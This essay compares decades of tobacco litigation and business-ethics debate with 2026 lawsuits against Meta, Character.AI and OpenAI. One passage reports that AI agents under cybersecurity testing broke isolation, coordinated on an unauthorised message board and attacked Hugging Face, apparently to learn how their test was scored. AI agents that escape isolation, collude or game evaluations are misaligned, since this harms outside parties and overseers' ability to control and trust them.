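The federal government sued the tobacco companies in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote to fight organised crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages in August 2006. She found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke, addiction, their control of nicotine, light cigarettes and their marketing to young people. She wrote that they had sold their product "with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

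The companies paid no damages. The government had wanted $280 billion in past profits, but an appeal court ruled in 2005 that the law's civil provisions allowed only orders that prevent future violations. Kessler concluded that the ruling also stopped her from making the companies pay for a national programme to help smokers quit. She banned terms such as "light", extended the release of documents, and ordered the companies to publish corrections, including statements that smoking kills and that they had designed cigarettes to be more addictive.

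The companies fought over the wording of the corrections for years. The corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, 11 years after Kessler's ruling, and in shops in 2023.

### The social media verdicts of March 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta within two days. The larger award came on 24 March in Santa Fe. New Mexico had sued in December 2023, and its lawyers based the case on Meta's design choices and public statements instead of what users posted (New Mexico Department of Justice, 2026). After nearly seven weeks of evidence, jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms (Associated Press, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026). They deliberated for less than a day and set penalties of $375 million (Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico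 court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*).

The next day a state jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become depressed and anxious. Meta blamed her difficult home life, and Google argued that YouTube was a video service she had not used very heavily. The jury awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, and assigned 70% of it to Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google are appealing the verdict.

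The $6 million award equals about 16 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. The verdict matters more as the result of a bellwether trial, a test case tried first to indicate how similar lawsuits are likely to end. Social media companies face more than 3,000 personal injury claims in the United States (Mekelburg, 2026, *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*). If each claim ended in a $6 million award, the total would be more than $18 billion, but other plaintiffs may have weaker evidence, and bellwether verdicts mostly influence settlement amounts.

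The second phase of New Mexico's case ran from 4 to 22 May, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Meta warned that it might withdraw its services from the state if it had to obey impractical orders (DRG News, 2026).

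On 6 August Biedscheid ruled for the state, comparing the platforms to factories and psychological harm to their pollution. He ordered safeguards that include a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for mental health screening, treatment and education over five years. IAPP's *A view from DC* distinguishes this fund, which pays to remedy harm, from the jury's $375 million, which punishes past misconduct. Because the judge tied the money to treatment and prevention, New Mexico will have less freedom to spend it on roads than states had with their tobacco payments.

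Together the two sums come to $942 million. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025 and that its share price fell by less than 0.5% after the ruling. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days. Meta said it would appeal against the August ruling, as it had against the jury's verdict.

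### Meta's August settlement compared with 1998

The case most like the 1998 tobacco litigation began in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. Meta calculated that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. A lawyer for California said the figure was closer to $193 billion and suggested Meta had chosen the larger number for shock value, according to Mekelburg.

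Meta settled eight days later. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to testify, but Mark Zuckerberg had not yet appeared. The deal covered claims by 47 states, including many outside the Oakland case (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge approved it for the 29 states the same day, after questioning lawyers about its terms and how Meta was handling legal privilege (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

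Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if rivals agree to similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Meta (2026) lists Texas as a 48th state and puts the total at about $18 billion. It says it will pay the last 30% only if YouTube and TikTok each pay a matching sum and adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks.

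By default, teenagers will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 am. Private messages are exempt, and only a parent can lift the limits. Meta must also silence most notifications during school hours, block cosmetic surgery filters and offer a feed that its algorithm has not personalised. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, adds that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and may not make deceptive statements about its safety features. California calls the rule on like counts a ban, whereas Meta says only that it will hide them by default.

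| | Cigarette companies, 1998 | Meta, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | About $206 billion over 25 years, then further payments without end | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years |
| What changes the payment | Inflation and cigarette sales | Whether rivals accept similar terms |
| Conduct | Limits on advertising and sponsorship, and closure of three industry bodies | Limits on how teenagers use the product, and on its design |
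| Duration | Permanent | Mostly ten years, but five for the time limit and night block unless rivals join |
| Access to information | Companies publish their litigation documents | An auditor inspects company records, and the public sees summaries |
| Claims that continue | Individual smokers' | Individuals' and school districts' |

Meta is paying much less than the cigarette companies did. The tobacco payments averaged over $8 billion a year, in dollars worth about twice as much as today's. Meta's guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue. Spreading them over a decade also reduces their cost. At an interest rate of 5%, ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion are worth about $9.8 billion now, close to the $10 billion legal expense that Meta expected to record. The Alaska Department of Law's *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest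 Big Tech Settlement* (2026) calls the deal one of the largest state consumer settlements outside tobacco. That is true, but it is a poor measure of how much the deal hurts a company of Meta's size. *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, who did not join the deal, called it a "weak payoff attempt".

The conduct terms are stronger than those of 1998 in one respect, because Meta has to change its product, while the cigarette companies changed how they advertised but could keep selling the same cigarette. The condition about rivals resembles the situation in 1954, when each cigarette company could accept an advertising restriction more easily if its competitors had to obey it too. Meta has a fair argument that teenagers will move to another app, but it loses little if YouTube and TikTok refuse, because it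 keeps about $5 billion and the looser limits.

The settlement is weakest on disclosure. Neither Meta's nor California's list of terms includes a public archive of company documents. An independent auditor will have access to staff, data and records that are not legally privileged, and will report to a committee of attorneys general, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta will also share data with a new research foundation when users consent. These arrangements could reveal more than old memos would about what the platforms do to teenagers now, but they are unlikely to reveal what executives knew in 2019. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states had relied heavily on internal research and messages that they obtained from Meta through the lawsuit. Because the trial ended after a week, some of that evidence was not heard in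 public, though more of it may come out in the thousands of individual and school-district suits that remain.

### The $25 billion privacy judgment

New Mexico won a much larger sum in a separate case about Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users and used it to target political advertising. The state's claim concerned what Facebook had told people about its handling of data, misinformation and hate speech. In September 2026 a jury counted 43 million violations of the state's consumer law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. This led to an initial figure of about $220 billion, which Judge Francis Mathew cut to $25 billion, plus 15% annual interest until Meta pays (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). He issued the order on 21 October (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta ordered to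 pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach*).

A state of about two million people has therefore won more money over privacy than 47 states accepted over harm to children. This is mostly because consumer laws multiply a fixed penalty by the number of violations, so a company that makes one misleading statement to millions of people can owe a very large sum even if no one shows how much harm it did. Mathew's figure works out at about $580 per violation. A higher court might still find it excessive. If it stands, it would cost Meta about five months of profit, plus interest of about $10 million a day.

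### Suits against AI developers

The first prominent AI case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and users' right to receive them. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

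Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but in early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. The company said the buyer would receive user data, except data from users under 18. Cigarette companies could pay claims for decades out of steady profits, but a start-up may have no money left for the people it harmed, and their most private conversations may be among its main assets.

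OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm. The best known is from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards to keep users engaged. OpenAI replied in court that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he broke the company's terms of use by getting around its protections.

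The last point resembles the old tobacco defence that smokers had accepted the risk. That argument is less convincing for a 16-year-old than for an adult, and few people read terms of use. But the first two points are real evidence about what caused his death.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In the October complaints, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. As in New Mexico's suit, a state can try to show that the company's public statements were false without first proving what killed a particular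 person.

California's suit of 16 November has no real tobacco precedent. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

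OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", acknowledging its seriousness without accepting legal fault. Investigators can establish what the agents did from computer records, so causation should be much easier to prove than in a suicide case. It will be harder to establish whether a careful developer would have expected the break-in. An event can still be foreseeable when nobody has seen one like it before, if the company knew that its agents could hack and sometimes tried to game their tests.

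### Causation in one person's illness

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Statistics can sometimes meet this standard for the cause of an illness. If an exposure multiplies a person's risk by R, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without it is (R − 1) / R. For lung cancer among smokers, R is about 10.8 and the share is 91%. If an app raised the risk of depression by 30%, R would be 1.3 and the share only 23%, so most depressed users would have been depressed anyway. The formula assumes that the study was unbiased and that the plaintiff resembles the people in it. The true share can also be higher if the exposure makes people ill earlier than they otherwise would have been.

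No study gives a reliable R for chatbots and suicide, so plaintiffs depend on evidence about the individual. No record exists of how each cigarette affected Rose Cipollone's lungs, but a chatbot company may have a timestamped record of every word its product wrote to a user. A jury can read how the conversation changed, but it cannot know what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone in despair may both talk to a chatbot more and be at greater risk for other reasons.

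The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm, even if her home life could also have been one. Their answer settles legal responsibility in her case but does not establish that social media causes depression in general. Similarly, the Miami jury's 1960 verdict did not establish that American Tobacco knew nothing.

### Product design, Section 230 and free speech

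Cigarettes are not speech, so tobacco companies could use the First Amendment to defend their advertising but not the product. Technology companies have broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta.

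Plaintiffs get around this by suing over design. In 2021 a federal appeal court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. The claim did not depend on anything another user had posted. Algorithms that recommend posts are harder to classify. One appeal court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, and so outside Section 230, while another ruled in 2025 that the law protected Facebook's. The New Mexico court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, and the Los Angeles judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content of posts. Even after winning, New Mexico's attorney general complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children online (KANW, 2026).

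Section 230 probably gives AI developers less help, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of passing on another user's post. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a hearing in 2023. The developers' remaining defenses are the First Amendment and the argument that information is not a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and refused to apply product liability to a mushroom guide whose mistakes had poisoned two readers so badly that they needed liver transplants. In the Character.AI case, however, Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, and said she was not yet prepared to hold that its output was speech. Another judge could easily disagree, because people value chatbots for their words, and a state that could punish any answer it considered harmful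 could also punish accurate answers about abortion or drugs.

Critics of the social media verdicts, including Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, argue that design mostly can't be separated from content. They say an endless feed of drying paint would hook nobody, so a jury that blames the feed is blaming the posts in it. They also worry about small sites. Section 230 lets a website end a weak case early and cheaply. If plaintiffs can avoid it by calling every editorial choice a design defect, a volunteer-run forum may remove lawful discussions of suicide or eating disorders because it can't afford a trial. New Mexico's lawyers criticised Meta for encrypting private messages. Encryption can hide predators, but it also protects many other people, including victims of abuse.

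The worry about small sites is serious, however large Meta's profits are. The paint example proves less than it seems to. A slot machine also needs prizes to be addictive, but its maker decides how often it pays out. A feature can be harmful because of how it delivers material that would be harmless in smaller amounts, and a court can examine autoplay or night-time notifications without judging any particular post.

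The objection is also weak against claims of deception. A company has no constitutional right to lie to customers about its product's safety, and the Santa Fe jury imposed its penalties for breaches of consumer law. Time limits raise a harder question because they restrict teenagers' access to all kinds of lawful speech. In 2023, the judge who later approved the August settlement ruled that Section 230 barred private plaintiffs from suing over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks. Meta has now agreed to both, so no higher court had to decide whether a state could impose them. But Meta can still challenge New Mexico's limit of 90 hours a month on appeal, because Biedscheid ordered it over the company's objections.

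## Is it wrong to profit from a product that harms its users?

Courts punished the cigarette companies mainly for deceiving the public. Selling cigarettes was legal and still is. Many critics think the companies would have done wrong even if they had been honest, either because they exploited customers who could not easily quit or because nobody should sell something so deadly. A shopkeeper who warned every customer that cigarettes are addictive and kill up to half of long-term users would still profit from addiction and early deaths.

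Tobacco executives once accepted in principle that selling a deadly product is wrong. In March 1954 George Weissman, the head of marketing at Philip Morris, said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that its product was harming people. In a 1984 deposition Curtis Judge, the president of Lorillard, testified that no one should sell "a product that is a proven cause of lung cancer". By their own standard, the companies had to close the business or dispute the proof of harm, and they chose to dispute it.

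### Friedman's rule against deception

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the best-known defence of profit as a company's proper goal, *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that an executive works for the shareholders. If the executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, the money comes from shareholders, customers or staff who did not choose the cause. Friedman compared this to a tax, which he thought only an elected government should impose. He also doubted that someone hired to run a company would know how to fight inflation or poverty.

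But Friedman also said that executives must respect the law and "ethical custom", and that companies must compete "without deception or fraud". The cigarette companies broke that last condition for decades by making false statements, as Judge Kessler found, so Friedman's argument does not justify their conduct. Friedman did not say whether silence also counts as deception, which matters for a company that quietly shelves a damaging study.

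An honest cigarette seller would probably pass Friedman's test. He has no separate rule about addictive products, and he doesn't explain how to tell what ethical custom forbids. In the 1950s, when nearly half of American adults smoked, custom plainly allowed people to sell cigarettes.

Friedman's argument also relies on governments to deal with the harm companies cause. An executive who lobbies to weaken warning labels and cancel local smoking bans cannot claim that public health is the government's job. Friedman's essay does not discuss this kind of lobbying, and a company can do it openly without committing fraud.

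### Stakeholders and market failures

In 1984 R. Edward Freeman, a business scholar, proposed that managers should consider the interests of everyone a company affects, including customers, workers, suppliers and neighbours. Under this approach, known as stakeholder theory, deceiving or exploiting customers is wrong unless something very important outweighs it. But the theory has no formula for weighing one group's interests against another's. A cigarette factory may support thousands of workers and farmers while its products kill thousands of smokers. Hardly anyone would put the jobs first, but they would have to reach that answer by their own judgment.

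Freeman also argued that managers should run a company as though it could serve its stakeholders indefinitely. In *CSR Business as Usual?*, Palazzo and Richter (2005) point out that leading anti-smoking groups, which are also stakeholders, do not want cigarette companies to survive.

The philosopher Joseph Heath starts from the reason societies let companies seek profit. He bases business ethics on market efficiency instead of rights or fairness, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* explains. An outcome is efficient in his sense if no change could benefit one person without hurting another. Competitive markets produce such outcomes under ideal conditions, which include well-informed buyers and no harm to outsiders. Economists call a departure from these conditions a market failure, and Heath's main rule for managers is not to exploit one. He also tells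 them to reduce the gap between what they and their customers know, to limit harm to outsiders, and not to oppose regulation that would correct a market failure.

Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs $2 to make and sells for $5. A smoker who thinks it harmless values it at $7 and expects to gain $2. If she would value it at only $1 knowing the risk, she loses $4 and the company gains $3. The company profits from her ignorance, and together they are $1 worse off. On Heath's approach, the companies were therefore wrong to keep the risks secret, and also wrong to lobby openly against rules that would have informed smokers or protected bystanders.

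Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that managers often can't know whether a sale exploits a market failure. That is a fair worry about an ordinary shop, but cigarette companies could learn this from their laboratories and market surveys.

Endörfer and Larue also object that an efficient market can allow terrible harm. They imagine two apple growers, Ann and Bob. Buyers come to prefer Bob's blue apples, the price of Ann's red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. The result is efficient because nobody could help Ann without making Bob worse off. In the same way, if smokers understood the danger and their smoke reached nobody else, their deaths would not by themselves make the cigarette market inefficient.

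Endörfer and Larue would add a rule against exploiting market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm. Whether this rule covers an honest cigarette company depends on whether addiction is a market failure. Many smokers want a cigarette now and also want to quit, so a manager told to satisfy customers' preferences has to decide which one counts.

### Can a tobacco company be socially responsible?

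The World Health Organization has called social responsibility in the tobacco industry an "inherent contradiction". Palazzo and Richter partly agree. They distinguish three things a company can show: competence (delivering what customers expect), integrity (obeying legal and moral rules and keeping promises), and benevolence (giving up some self-interest for the common good). They think a cigarette company can achieve integrity at best, because its product kills people. In 2005, much of the public did not trust cigarette companies even to act with integrity.

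Giving to charity does not solve the problem of profiting from a harmful product. In 1999 Philip Morris spent $75 million on good causes and $100 million advertising those donations. Palazzo and Richter would let the company keep funding work against domestic violence if it stopped publicizing its support. They also want cigarette companies to stop lobbying and to consider leaving scientific statements to bodies such as the WHO.

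Even a company that did all this would have a problem with marketing. It needs new customers because its old ones die early, and people usually become loyal to a brand when they are young. Advertising aimed at smokers aged 25 to 35 also attracts non-smokers and teenagers who look up to people that age. Palazzo and Richter suggest that a responsible company might cut its marketing substantially even if its competitors did not. That would cost it a lot of money, and they don't explain why shareholders would accept the loss.

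Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008) quotes Stacey Smith of Business for Social Responsibility, who took a more favourable view and said that tobacco companies could be socially responsible despite selling a dangerous product. This is defensible if she meant that they could act with integrity. But the same article describes research on British American Tobacco's Malaysian business, whose social programmes had helped it win a good public image and light regulation. The Malaysian government was also the business's largest local shareholder. Social programmes that help a company avoid rules that would save its customers' lives may do more harm than good.

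### Do smokers consent?

The usual defence of selling cigarettes is that adults know the risk and choose to take it. Societies let people climb mountains and ride motorcycles, and tobacco companies argue that smokers deserve the same freedom.

In his 1989 book *No Smoking*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin replied that people consent to a risk only if they understand it and could reasonably refuse it. An addicted smoker can't easily refuse the next cigarette. Goodin's argument has less force for people who started as adults, because they arguably accepted the risk of addiction, much as someone who signs a contract accepts its later burdens. But most smokers started as teenagers, at an age when the law would not hold them to most contracts.

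The economist W. Kip Viscusi challenged the idea that smokers do not understand the danger. He used a 1985 survey that asked more than 3,000 Americans how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43, and among smokers it was 37. Viscusi put the true number at 5 to 10. Tobacco industry lawyers had commissioned the survey, and Viscusi later testified for the companies. But a later British estimate put the risk at about 16% by age 75 for men who keep smoking, which is also well below the smokers' guess.

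Viscusi's case is weaker for the overall risk of death. In a smaller survey, smokers guessed that nearly half of all smokers would die from smoking. He thought this was also too high, because he estimated the true share at 18% to 36%. WHO now puts the share at up to half, so the smokers may have been about right.

The psychologist Paul Slovic answered that a person can know a statistic without understanding what it means for them. Many young smokers believed smoking was deadly in the long run but thought the next few years would do them no harm, and they expected to quit in time. About a third of American high-school seniors who smoked a pack a day predicted they would not be smoking in five years. When researchers followed up such students five or six years later, only 13% had quit. In another survey, more than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start if they had the choice again.

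Slovic's evidence is more relevant to consent, because the risk new smokers underestimate most is that they will be unable to quit. Viscusi's figures also do little to excuse the companies. If smokers in 1985 overestimated the risk of lung cancer, they did so despite thirty years of industry advertising and public statements meant to reassure them.

Some economists have also questioned whether smoking is a well-informed, rational choice. *Letter from America* (Deaton, 2000) describes work by David Cutler, Joseph Newhouse and Jonathan Gruber, who valued each year of life saved at $150,000 and concluded that the price rise after the 1998 settlement had made smokers better off. In standard theory, a higher price can only hurt a well-informed buyer who chooses rationally, so the three economists had to reject that theory for the decision to smoke.

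Tobacco companies still defend their business by appealing to smokers' choice. *Looking back and planning ahead*, a study of tobacco policy in New Zealand, quotes Japan Tobacco International's complaint that a "dramatic reduction" in nicotine would amount to "prohibition". Smokers could still have bought cigarettes under that policy, so the complaint implies that they are really paying for nicotine. In 1984 Robert Bexon, an executive at Imperial Tobacco in Canada, told colleagues that without addiction the company "would not sell a cigarette next week". Millions of smokers have quit, so the New Zealand study goes too far in arguing that addiction removes choice. But addiction does make refusing much harder, and the companies knew this when they set the nicotine dose.

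### Profit per death

Medical Xpress (2011) quotes the investor Warren Buffett on why cigarettes are a good business: "It costs a penny to make. Sell it for a dollar. It's addictive." According to Nautilus, Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian of science who has testified against the industry, assumed that companies make about a penny of profit per cigarette and that one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked. A million cigarettes would then bring in about $10,000 in profit, so Proctor concluded that a human life is worth about that much to a cigarette manufacturer. He used the same assumptions to estimate how many deaths individual factories cause each year. Cigarette Citadels' *Starting to Visualize the Health Effects of Cigarette Factories* reproduces his table of these estimates.

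The death rate per cigarette can be checked in two ways. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Harms of Cigarette Smoking* (2026) attributes 5.8 million deaths a year to smoking. Proctor put peak world consumption at about 6 trillion cigarettes a year, which gives 0.97 deaths per million cigarettes. This is only approximate, because people who die today smoked most of their cigarettes years ago. The second way is to consider someone who smokes 20 a day for 50 years, or 365,000 cigarettes. If half of such smokers die from the habit, there is one death for every 730,000 cigarettes.

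The figure of one cent in profit per cigarette is far too low for the United States today. Altria's 2024 profit from smoked products, divided by the number of cigarettes it shipped, was about 16 cents per cigarette.

| | Profit per cigarette | Cigarettes per death | Profit per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proctor's assumptions | 1 cent | 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Altria's 2024 profit, Proctor's death rate | 16 cents | 1,000,000 | $160,000 |
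| Altria's 2024 profit, half of pack-a-day smokers die | 16 cents | 730,000 | About $120,000 |

All three results are tiny compared with the $7.9 million at which the US Food and Drug Administration valued a life in 2010, when it proposed new cigarette warnings. Regulators base such values on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death.

But a low profit per death does not prove that selling a product is wrong. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, or 400 for each death. A carmaker that earned $2,000 per vehicle would make $800,000 per death, but most people think selling cars is acceptable because cars are so useful.

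The better question is whether smokers get enough from cigarettes to justify the danger. If a life is valued at $7.9 million and every million cigarettes cause one death, the risk costs a smoker $158 per pack of 20. If each death takes only ten years of life, valued at $100,000 each, the cost is $20 a pack. Viscusi and Joni Hersch later estimated the cost per pack at $222 for men and $94 for women. Some smokers may enjoy a pack that much, but most say they want to quit, which is hard to reconcile with valuing cigarettes so highly.

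### Early deaths as savings

The consultancy Arthur D. Little studied how smoking affected the Czech state's finances for Philip Morris, and the study became public in 2001. Czech officials had complained that smoking was expensive for the state. The consultants calculated that smoking had brought the state a net gain of 5.8 billion koruna, or about $147 million, in 1999. Most of this came from tobacco taxes, but the state saved about 1.2 billion koruna because smokers who had died early no longer needed health care, pensions or housing.

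Health campaigners in the United States ran an advertisement showing a corpse with a toe tag that read "$1,227", the saving for each dead smoker. Philip Morris apologised, saying the study showed "a complete and unacceptable disregard of basic human values", and cancelled similar studies in other countries.

The study put no value on the years that smokers lost. If it had counted even $100,000 for each of the roughly 20,000 Czechs who died from smoking each year, the cost would have been $2 billion, more than ten times the surplus. By the study's reasoning, the state would also gain by refusing to treat pensioners with cancer. The study also treated taxes as a benefit, although they only move money from smokers to the state. A finance ministry forecasting its pension bill has good reason to count early deaths, and economists had done this before. People were outraged because the company selling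 the cigarettes had presented its customers' deaths as a benefit.

### "If we don't sell it, someone else will"

A cigarette company can argue that closing down would save nobody, because its customers would switch to another brand. Palazzo and Richter say that if all the legal companies closed, "uncontrollable Mafia organizations" would certainly replace them. *Can tobacco control endgame analysis learn anything from the US experience* (2013) warns that most plans to end smoking could create large black markets, with corruption and violence.

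South Africa banned tobacco sales for about five months in 2020. According to *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa*, the media were reporting within weeks that illegal cigarettes were widely available. An online survey of more than 12,000 people found that most smokers had not quit and could still buy cigarettes. Most of those who quit did so in the first four or five weeks. But this ban was sudden, temporary and imposed during a pandemic, and one that governments prepared for over several years might work better.

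South Africa's experience is also poor evidence of what happens when one company leaves a legal market. Suppose a company that sells 100 billion cigarettes a year closes, and its rivals replace 95% of those sales. People then smoke 5 billion fewer cigarettes a year, which prevents about 5,000 deaths at Proctor's rate. At a penny of profit per cigarette, the company gives up $1 billion a year, or $200,000 for each death prevented. The replacement argument weakens Proctor's claim that a company values a life at $10,000, but it does not show that leaving would achieve nothing.

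The argument also applies only to the decision to sell. It can't excuse deception, since a company that expects others to sell cigarettes anyway can still tell the truth about its own. And it gives no reason to oppose rules that would bind every seller, because an executive who sincerely wanted to stop but feared being replaced should welcome them.

AI developers have made the same argument from the beginning. In May 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, has argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

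AI developers' case for joining the race is stronger than the tobacco version, because they claim they will make the product safer, not just that staying out would make no difference. A careful developer might invent safeguards that others copy, or give governments better advice. But it might also speed up the race. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if a careful company stays out. If the company joins, and its safety work cuts that chance by 2 percentage points but the added competition raises it by 3, the chance rises to 11%. Nobody can measure these effects well, and people who want to build AI have a reason to be optimistic about them. OpenAI was meant to be the safer alternative to Google, and then Anthropic the safer alternative to OpenAI, so two leading competitors have already joined the race on this argument.

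The developers' record on regulation is some evidence of how sincerely they hold this view. Anthropic supported SB 53 but had asked California to weaken SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Either company may have honestly objected to the details, but a developer that cites competition as its reason for taking risks should look hard for a rule it can support.

### Uncertain harm and people who never chose it

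Selling cigarettes in 1947 was not wrong in the way it became later. That year Willard Greenwald, the research director of Philip Morris, wrote in an internal document that the company did not want anyone to smoke if it was dangerous to their health. He had no obvious reason to lie to his colleagues, and the main studies linking smoking to lung cancer had not yet appeared.

If companies waited until they were certain a product was safe, they would never sell anything. Palazzo and Richter suggested in 2005 that mobile phone companies might one day face the same pressure as tobacco companies because of a possible link between phones and cancer. Research since then has mostly found no such link, and a ban would have deprived people of a very useful product for no benefit. A company that suspects harm can reasonably keep selling while it investigates, provided it tells customers what it doesn't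 know and changes course if the results are bad. Reynolds gave up a chance to investigate when it closed its animal laboratory in 1970.

A smoker's consent does not excuse harm to other people. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists bar staff and the partners and children of smokers among those who breathe other people's smoke. Bar staff could in theory avoid it by changing jobs, but children can't leave home. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought society should let adults harm themselves, accepted that it could stop them from harming others.

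Many of the possible harms of AI, like those of second-hand smoke, fall on people who don't use the product. A person who has never used a chatbot can still lose money to a scammer who uses one, or die in a disaster that an AI system helps to cause. If a developer thought its next model had a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, mostly of people who had not agreed to the risk. The low probability would not make the risk acceptable, although large enough benefits to the people bearing it might.

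Friedman's comparison with taxation can also apply to an executive who exposes the public to a risk for profit, because the public had no vote in that decision either. If Friedman was right about taxes, a government rather than the company should decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

### Scientists, lawyers and engineers

Friedman thought that only people have responsibilities in the full sense. He wrote that an executive may feel bound by conscience "to refuse to work for particular corporations". On this view, it is up to each employee to decide whether to work for a company whose product harms its users.

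In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a person's share of the blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the person contributed to it, what they knew, and whether they shared its purpose. On this view, people at the same company can deserve very different amounts of blame. Victor DeNoble joined Philip Morris to help make cigarettes safer and tried to publish what he found. A lawyer who defends a cigarette company in court is doing a legitimate job, because even guilty defendants are entitled to a defence. But Kendrick Wells, the Brown & Williamson lawyer who planned to clear biological studies out of its files, was helping to conceal research.

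Employees who speak up about their company can face lawsuits or financial loss. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research, lost his job in 1993 and later told journalists and a Mississippi court what he knew about the company's handling of nicotine and additives. The company sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement and dropped the case only as part of the 1997 settlement talks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares.

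Most employees never face such a dramatic choice, and many do not think they are doing anything wrong. In the University of Bath's *New research explains why Corporate Social Responsibility is unlikely to change*, Anna Gilmore, who led its tobacco research group, says that executives in other industries have also been dishonest about harm. She suggests that managers may typically start by assuming their company is already socially responsible. Managers who believe this will tend to see critics as misinformed and a damaging study as a public relations problem.

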